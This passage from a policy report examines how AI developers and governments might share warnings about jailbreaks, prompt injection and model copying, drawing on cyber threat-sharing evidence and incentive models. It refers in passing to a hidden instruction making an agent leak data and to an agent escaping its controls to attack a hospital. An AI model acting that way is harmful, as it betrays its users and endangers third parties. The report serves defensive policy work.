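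There is a reasonable case for Paul's position. The 2026 order covers only three government bodies and five platforms, so a future administration could use a different agency or pressure AI developers instead. Secrecy also makes improper pressure harder to discover, which is a reason to open the records.

But most of those records have nothing to do with speech. A hospital's report of a break-in could be published, and the hospital might then not report the next one. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the 2015 Act with the agency that shares its initials. The Act's definition of a threat already excludes anything the First Amendment protects, so the Act gives little protection to anyone who reports a political opinion. Even the Trump administration's cyber officials have asked for a renewal without conditions, according to Starks (2026) in *Business groups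 mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*.

The delay also affects work that is plainly about security. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) quotes a July 2026 letter in which several industry associations told House leaders that Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, would be "fundamentally at risk" without the Act. The letter attributes this view to the administration, but the associations also have a reason to stress the danger because they want the Act renewed. Congress could address Paul's concern in a separate law limiting what any agency may ask a company to suppress, whether or not the request concerns cyber security.

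### Limits on government warnings

A narrow definition of a threat would help most. An exchange could cover methods that make a model disobey its user or operator, methods that get past safeguards against a short list of serious harms, and large-scale copying. All three cases in this report would qualify, but a complaint about a model's politics would not. The list of harms would need care, because few people object when a model refuses to explain nerve agents, but more would object if it refused to write satire about a president.

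This definition would miss some influence campaigns. A foreign government might publish thousands of ordinary articles, with no hidden instructions, in the hope that developers will train models on them. Officials could describe such a campaign in a public report, which would let everyone judge the evidence and put less pressure on any one company.

Agencies could also publish their private warnings after, say, 90 days. If a jailbreak described in a warning still worked, they could leave out the prompt but publish the subject and exactly what they had asked the developer to do. The Senate Commerce Committee wants more openness about agencies' contacts with companies, and a way for platforms to report improper pressure. AI developers could use the same system.

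Some warnings would have to stay secret for longer. An outside reviewer could read them, but would need clear powers. The committee complains that CISA was slow to answer its department's inspector general, who never questioned whether the agency had authority for its work on misinformation.

Limits that are too broad or vague can stop useful warnings. In 2023, a federal judge restricted contacts between officials and platforms in the case that became *Murthy*. Michigan Public (2024) reports that the FBI then stopped meeting social media companies to share information about foreign influence campaigns. The Supreme Court later suspended the judge's order. A written list of permitted warnings would make cautious officials less likely to stop sending warnings altogether.

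### Who is left out?

The Frontier Model Forum's members are all large American companies. A small company that builds a medical chatbot on a downloaded model may face the same jailbreak as Google but have no security team or contact at CISA. The 2015 Act directs agencies to consider the difficulties of small businesses when sharing advice on good practice, but it gives no company a right to a warning.

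For open-weight projects, it may be unclear whom to warn, though companies that host such a model for customers can at least add a filter. Academic researchers need to publish, so a sharing group that admits them has to agree on a publication date with them in advance.

Early warning could give members a commercial advantage. A developer that hears about an attack three weeks before its rivals can fix its model and then advertise that the model resists the attack. The Forum's limits on how members use each other's jailbreaks do not prevent this. There seems to be no public evidence that any member has won business this way.

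American antitrust law doesn't give outsiders a general right to join a threat-sharing group. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a cooperative did not automatically break the law by expelling a competitor. Judges are more suspicious if a group has market power or controls something rivals need to compete. An excluded developer could argue that jailbreak warnings are something it needs to compete, but it would probably have to show that it had lost customers without them.

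Members have good reasons to worry about leaks, but they could admit developers of any size that can keep secrets and respond quickly. Developers that fall short could still get a filter, or a test that someone else runs, on the day the members get the details. A neutral coordinator may find this easier than a group of competitors would. When the CERT Coordination Center warned companies about two jailbreaks in 2025, it notified the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek on the same day as Google and OpenAI.

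### Warnings across borders

Governments sometimes share information about ordinary cyber attacks widely. After Salt Typhoon, a group linked to the Chinese state, broke into American telecommunications networks, companies and the FBI worked together on the response. Brown (2026) says in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* that this work led to information being shared with 80 other countries whose networks were also targets. Brown, a lawyer whose firm advises companies on such matters, gives the 2015 Act some of the credit, though the countries might have received the information without it.

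Governments share secret intelligence less freely. By convention, the country that supplies it decides whether the recipient may pass it on. In case C, where a network of accounts copies a model, suppose Britain told the NSA who was paying for the accounts. The NSA would normally need British consent to tell OpenAI. A developer outside the Five Eyes countries, such as Mistral, would depend on its own government being told.

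Allies also can't assume they will have access to American models. The June 2026 ban on foreign users of two Anthropic models applied even to citizens of countries that help the United States test AI. Those countries could still have received a written warning about an attack, but their experts could not have reproduced it on either model.

China is both a possible recipient of warnings and a suspected source of attacks. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments planned another exchange by November.

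Such a channel could be valuable if an American company's agent escaped its controls and attacked a Chinese hospital. A quick message would help the hospital and might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. Both governments would also benefit from stopping a jailbreak that helps terrorists make a biological weapon. But a warning that a Chinese model is vulnerable to the jailbreak would reveal that Americans had been testing the model, and the recipient might use the jailbreak against American models before fixing its own. In case C, the United States would be reluctant to tell Beijing which accounts it suspected if it thought Chinese companies were running them.

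In 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed on a hotline for cyber disputes, but it did not prevent later Chinese campaigns such as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. A hotline can still be useful for accidents, because both sides want to avoid a misunderstanding, but neither side has much reason to report attacks it ordered.

### Is a developer easier to sue after a warning?

The 2015 Act does not require companies to act on a warning, and an agency's voluntary advice does not become binding when a company receives it. But someone harmed by an attack can sue a developer for negligence without relying on the Act. They would generally have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and caused the harm as a result. A warning would be useful evidence because it makes it hard for the developer to claim the attack was unforeseeable.

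The data breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company, shows how this can happen with software. In March 2017, the Department of Homeland Security warned about a serious flaw in a program Equifax used. The company's security team ordered staff to fix it within 48 hours but didn't check that anyone had, according to the Federal Trade Commission's 2019 complaint. Intruders then stole data on about 147 million people, and Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle claims by federal and state authorities. The settlement set no legal precedent, but lawyers at other companies have probably noticed the amount.

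A case about a jailbreak would be harder to win. Equifax had a patch to install, while a developer may have only an imperfect filter. In case B, where the jailbreak breaches no computer, the victim may be a stranger whom a criminal chose to hurt, and courts have not settled when an AI developer owes such a person a duty of care. The developer could also argue that the criminal would have found another jailbreak. The victim has an easier claim in case A, where a hidden instruction makes an agent leak data, because they are a customer and the developer could have limited where the agent sent data.

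The Act's protection from lawsuits over receiving threat information would probably not help the developer, because the victim would be suing over what the developer failed to do afterwards. This argument is not settled law.

If warnings make lawsuits against them easier to win, some companies may prefer not to receive warnings, but a 1932 shipping case suggests that this could be a mistake. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm, partly because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be careless. A court might take the same view of an AI developer that stayed out of an exchange to avoid receiving warnings.

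Legislators could reward companies for handling warnings properly. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business that follows a recognised security framework has a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches. A similar law could protect a developer that tested each serious warning within a set time and recorded why it did or did not act. It would need to protect sensible decisions to leave some jailbreaks unfixed, or developers would install poor filters just to reduce their legal risk.

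### Agencies that test, warn and buy

The US government tests AI models, warns their developers, buys the models and spies on people who use them. These roles can conflict. If the NSA learned how to hijack an agent that foreign officials use, it could tell the developer or keep the method secret and use it for spying. A department that depended on one company's model might play down that model's weaknesses, or use a bad test result to negotiate a lower price.

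The government has faced the first of these conflicts with software. The NSA reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years, until thieves obtained its tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry ransomware used the same flaw to disrupt British hospitals and many other victims. Since then, the White House has published rules under which several agencies jointly decide whether to disclose a newly discovered flaw. The rules were written for software and hardware, and it is unclear whether they would cover a jailbreak or a way of hijacking an AI agent.

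Combining the jobs has some advantages. The Defense Department has a strong reason to find and report weaknesses in models its own staff use, and the NSA's experience of attacking systems makes it better at testing them. Separating the jobs completely would lose some of that knowledge. It would be enough to keep contract staff away from test results until the developer has received them, and to require an agency to warn the developer by a set deadline unless officials from outside that agency agree to a delay.

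## Does sharing threat intelligence reduce attacks?

It is hard to tell whether the warnings that companies and agencies share prevent attacks. The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members improved their safeguards after exchanging jailbreaks, but it has given no example of an attack that a warning prevented. Ordinary cyber security has a much longer record of sharing, so it is the best place to look for evidence.

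Researchers can measure how much information organisations share, how quickly recipients respond, or how many attacks fail as a result. Prevented attacks matter most but are the hardest to count, because defenders rarely learn about attacks that did not happen. Most evidence is therefore about volume and speed, and both can improve without any fall in attacks. A feed might carry a million addresses that attackers abandoned last week, or a hospital might install updates twice as fast but still install them too late to prevent an attack.

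### Automated Indicator Sharing

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is a free CISA service that passes indicators between participants' computers. If one participant uploads the address of a malicious server, other participants' software can start blocking it without waiting for an analyst. The 2015 Act required CISA's parent department to set up a system for receiving threat information, and CISA created AIS in 2016.

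In September 2024, the department's inspector general reported that the number of AIS participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators by 93 per cent, according to The Record, a cyber security news site. The inspector general partly blamed CISA's lack of a strategy to recruit and keep organisations that contribute data. CISA had also not worked out what the service cost. The number of indicators fell because a key federal agency had stopped contributing over unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system to AIS, according to The Washington Times (2024).

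A later audit, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), extends the figures to 2024. The totals include a few defensive measures as well as indicators.

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

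The number of participants had little to do with the number of indicators shared. Half of the participants left in 2021, but the number of indicators fell by only 18 per cent. In 2022, participation fell by a tenth, but the number of indicators fell by 92 per cent because the agency that left had been supplying about 9 million of them.

One company, a cyber security platform that joined in March 2024, was responsible for most of that year's recovery. It supplied 89 per cent of the indicators in the public collection and 83 per cent of those in the federal one. It added more than 4 million to each, and the yearly total appears to be the sum of the collections, so that total probably counts many indicators twice.

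CISA put the running cost of AIS at about $1 million a month. At that rate, each indicator cost about $11 in 2023 and just over $1 in 2024. The drop came mainly from one new contributor, and nobody had shown that its indicators stopped more attacks, so the lower figure is not evidence that AIS had become ten times better value.

The service had problems even at its peak. DHS OIG (2022) found that participation and the volume of shared information grew in 2019 and 2020, but that CISA made limited progress in improving the information's quality. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* quotes the auditors as saying the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats".

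The 2025 audit reports that participants found AIS useful and said it helped protect their systems. But only ten of the 135 participants the auditors asked for their views replied. All ten were private organisations, and they may well have been the keenest users. The audit assessed whether the department had met the requirements of the 2015 Act, and it did not measure how many attacks AIS had stopped.

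### How good are threat feeds?

*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) examined 47 feeds of suspicious internet addresses and 8 feeds of file hashes, collected mostly between December 2017 and July 2018. Most addresses appeared in only one feed, including 73 per cent of those listed for scanning the internet for weaknesses, 88 per cent of those listed for guessing passwords, and over 97 per cent of those in other categories, such as spam.

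This lack of overlap is a good reason to share, because each organisation knows things that others do not. It also suggests that all of them together may miss a great deal.

To measure how much scanning the feeds catch, Li and colleagues used a "network telescope", a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Anyone who scans the whole internet will hit it sooner or later. In three months it recorded scans from 20.7 million addresses, and all the scanning feeds combined listed only 1.7 per cent of them. The feeds listed only about 10 per cent of the busier scanners, which probed more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day. Most feeds typically listed a scanner one to three days after the telescope first recorded it.

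Some feeds also contained harmless addresses. One listed an address belonging to GitHub, where programmers store and share code, so a software company that automatically blocked everything in that feed could have interrupted its own work.

These results are old, although the researchers found similar patterns in data from 2016. Scanning is also a mild and very common threat, and feed operators may leave out minor scanners on purpose. The coverage figure is therefore weak evidence of how well feeds track serious campaigns.

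Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, came closer to that question by studying two leading commercial vendors. Such vendors charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year and do not let customers pass on the data, so one of the researchers worked as an intern at a company that subscribed to both. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, but on average only 2.5 to 4 per cent of the indicators for these groups, depending on the type, appeared in both vendors' data.

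That overlap is very low. If each vendor had independently found half of a group's indicators, about a third of their combined list would have come from both. The vendors may look in different places, so the overlap doesn't show exactly how much they miss, but it is probably a lot.

When both vendors did list the same indicator, one was more than a month behind the other on average, though this finding is less reliable because it comes from only 44 indicators. The researchers also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid intelligence. They cared more about saving their analysts' time than about coverage. One of them, at an oil and gas company, said that a network of companies in the same industry often had information before the paid vendors did. This is encouraging for ISACs, but it is one person's impression.

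Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022), in *Helping hands*, found that the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, which had more than 4,000 volunteer members, mostly collected information the industry already had. The coalition automatically checked members' submissions against VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many security scanners. These checks kept false alarms low, but they also rejected many submissions and filled the blocklist with ordinary phishing sites.

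The coalition was more useful on its own subject, COVID-19. Existing systems already covered 58 per cent of all the web domains on its blocklist, but only 25 per cent of those related to COVID-19. A specialised group can apparently find threats that general services miss, provided that its quality checks do not remove new findings.

Feeds also tend to carry the kinds of information that go out of date fastest. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 6 million objects in the STIX format from ten public sources. Over 90 per cent were malware signatures or web addresses. The sources listed 72 per cent of the web addresses no later than the day VirusTotal had them, but were much slower to list the malware signatures. Only 0.09 per cent of the indicators came with a rule that security software could use to detect an attack. Companies may share better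 information privately, which this study would have missed.

### Do warnings speed up repairs?

A warning about a software flaw usually calls for a specific action, such as installing an update, which makes the response easier to measure. Bitsight, a company that scans for security weaknesses, found that the median time to fix a flaw was 174 days if it was in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue and 621 days if it was not, The Record reported in 2024.

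The catalogue may explain only part of this difference, because flaws that attackers have already used probably get more attention from vendors and the press anyway. The difference also varies with severity. According to Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?*, organisations fixed flaws in the catalogue 3.5 times faster overall, but only 2.6 times faster when the flaws were critical. For medium-severity flaws, there was almost no difference.

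CISA reported a much smaller effect. It told SecurityWeek that organisations fixed vulnerabilities in its catalogue nine days faster on average, or 36 days faster if the affected system was connected to the internet. CISA used the mean, Bitsight used the median, and they studied different organisations, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

There is better evidence that requiring organisations to fix flaws helps. Federal agencies must fix a list of flaws by deadlines that CISA sets, and Bitsight found that they were 63 per cent more likely than other organisations to meet those deadlines. Only 40 per cent of other organisations met them, according to SC Media. Because both groups were compared on the same flaws and deadlines, this comparison is fairer than one between different flaws, though agencies and companies differ in other ways. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal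 to 9* (2026) also reports faster repairs in regulated sectors such as health care and telecommunications, presumably because of regulation.

But a faster repair may still come too late. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, which set the deadlines, reports that attackers used 42 per cent of exploited flaws on the day of disclosure and 75 per cent within 28 days. An organisation that takes 174 days to repair a flaw instead of 621 is still vulnerable during those first weeks. It gains some protection, however, because attackers continue to use many flaws for years.

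Abbasi, who works for the security vendor Qualys, similarly reports that over four years security teams closed 6.5 times as many repair tickets, but the share of critical flaws still open after a week rose from 56 to 63 per cent. Qualys sells products for managing such flaws, so it has an interest in showing that current methods are failing.

The dates in these studies can also be wrong. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) found that 40 per cent of the exploitation dates in their first measurement were actually the dates when someone published a way to exploit the flaw. One catalogue used the flaw's publication date for 11 per cent of its entries, which makes it look as if attacks began immediately. CISA's older figures may contain similar mistakes.

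To show that warnings prevent attacks, researchers would have to compare break-ins at organisations that received them with break-ins at similar organisations that did not. This is difficult because companies that join exchanges often have better security teams. They may suffer fewer break-ins for that reason, or report more because they notice more. An exchange could avoid this problem by sending some low-risk warnings to a random half of its members a few days early, but it would be hard to justify making the other half wait for an urgent one.

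### Why companies take more than they give

An exchange cannot reduce attacks if nobody contributes to it. *Sharing Is Caring*, by Jesus, Bains and Chang, points out that most threat feeds come from specialised businesses, which have a commercial interest in not publishing what they know in time to stop an attack. Most AI developers do not sell threat feeds, but they may still prefer to receive reports without sending any.

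Suppose two developers have each found a jailbreak that also works on the other's model. A developer gains 5 points from receiving a report and loses 2 points from sending one, through staff time, legal risk and lost advantage over its competitor. These numbers are invented. The table shows what one developer gains under several rules, and the other developer faces the same choices.

| Rule | Both share | Only this developer shares | Only the other shares | Neither shares |
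|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | 3 | −2 | 5 | 0 |
| Only contributors receive reports | 3 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Anonymity cuts the cost of sharing to 1 | 4 | −1 | 5 | 0 |
| Penalty of 3 for withholding | 3 | −2 | 2 | −3 |

With no special rule, a developer always does better by withholding. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other developer shares, and 0 instead of −2 if the other withholds. Both therefore withhold and get 0, although each would get 3 if both shared, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

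A membership rule that gives reports only to contributors stops developers from benefiting without sharing. A developer that expects the other to share now does better by sharing too, but one that expects the other to withhold still does better by withholding, so the two need some reason to trust each other. Members could also satisfy the rule by sending worthless reports.

Trust is easier if the developers expect to keep exchanging reports. Suppose they agree to share until one of them withholds, and then to stop for good. Withholding gains a developer 2 points once but loses it 3 points in every later round. Let *p* be the chance that each round is followed by another. The expected number of later rounds is *p*/(1 − *p*), so sharing is better when

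3*p*/(1 − *p*) > 2, or *p* > 0.4.

The leading developers will probably deal with each other for years, so they should pass this test easily. Noticing when one of them withholds information is harder, because a developer cannot see which jailbreaks its competitor has found.

Anonymity reduces what a developer loses by sharing, but a developer in this example still gains 1 point by withholding. It would share if it received something worth more than 1 point in return for its report, such as free testing or advice. Anonymity can work alongside a membership rule if a coordinator knows who sent each report and hides the names from other members.

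A penalty for withholding makes sharing the better choice, whatever the other developer does, if the expected penalty is more than 2 points. If a regulator catches only a quarter of those who withhold, the penalty has to be more than 8 points. Compulsion can also backfire if developers send only the minimum the law requires. If sending a report still loses the sender 2 points, but the report is so vague that the recipient gains only 1, each developer ends up a point worse off than with no exchange.

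The table also leaves out benefits to the public. In case B, where the jailbreak doesn't breach any computer, most of the benefit of a warning may go to people a criminal would otherwise have hurt. Developers that consider only their own costs will therefore share too little, which is a good argument for governments to pay for some of the testing and legal work.

### The 2026 survey of priorities

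Specialists in AI security want more sharing despite the thin evidence. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts about what the field should do next. After preliminary interviews, 14 people from industry, government and civil society refined and scored a list of priorities at a workshop. Seven others judged how hard each would be to carry out.

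Information and incident sharing ranked second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems. It ranked sixth for cost-effectiveness, which also accounted for the effort required and how much was already being done. A public hub of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness.

Some of the researchers work for Irregular, which tests AI models and helped design the survey. The company could profit from several of the recommendations, especially those on testing and auditing. This conflict of interest matters less for information sharing. RAND, the research organisation that employs several of the others, had independent reviewers check the paper.

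The ranking shows that a group of well-informed people think sharing is valuable and that there is too little of it, but it can't establish that sharing works. Some participants may have seen a warning stop an attack, but we can't tell from their scores. The exact positions may not mean much either, because only 14 people gave scores. If one person had changed a score by three points, the average would have moved by about 0.2, which could be enough to swap two priorities with similar scores.

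### What carries over to AI models?

Like AIS, an exchange for AI developers would probably depend on a few contributors, and it could lose much of its information if one leading company left. Its organisers should care more about whether each leading developer sends its serious reports than about the total number of reports. Having few developers also helps, because staff at six companies can get to know each other in a way that the 304 participants in AIS could not.

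The findings on slow repairs apply less well to hosted models, because the developer does not have to wait for customers to install an update. Stopping a jailbreak could still take a long time if the developer has to retrain the model. Customers can also add to the delay when the model is open-weight. The same could happen in case A, where a hidden instruction makes an agent leak data, because the companies using the agent might have to change its permissions themselves.

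Feeds of exact prompts would probably perform worse than feeds of internet addresses. An exchange could collect a million jailbreaks while its members' models remained vulnerable to paraphrases of them. Jin and colleagues' findings suggest that participants will not send anything more useful by default, so an exchange should ask for a description of the technique and a test that recipients can run.

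The findings on late indicators matter most for case C, where a network of accounts copies a model. A month's delay, like the one between the two commercial vendors, could make a warning almost useless if the operators had already replaced their addresses and payment details.

Developers may find each other's jailbreaks useful even though feeds overlap little, because the overlap reflects which attacks organisations observe, while the value of a jailbreak report depends on whether the method works on the recipient's model, as some did in CAISI's hijacking competition. The COVID-19 coalition's experience suggests that an exchange needs people who can test jailbreaks. If it accepted only those that somebody else had already confirmed, it would reject the newest ones.

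Developers of hosted models may be able to measure prevented attacks better than network defenders can. They can search their logs for attempts to use a technique, then compare how many succeeded before and after they added a defence in response to a warning. They can also run the same reworded attacks on the old and new versions of the model. Neither method would show whether attackers had moved to another company's model, so several developers would need to publish their results together.
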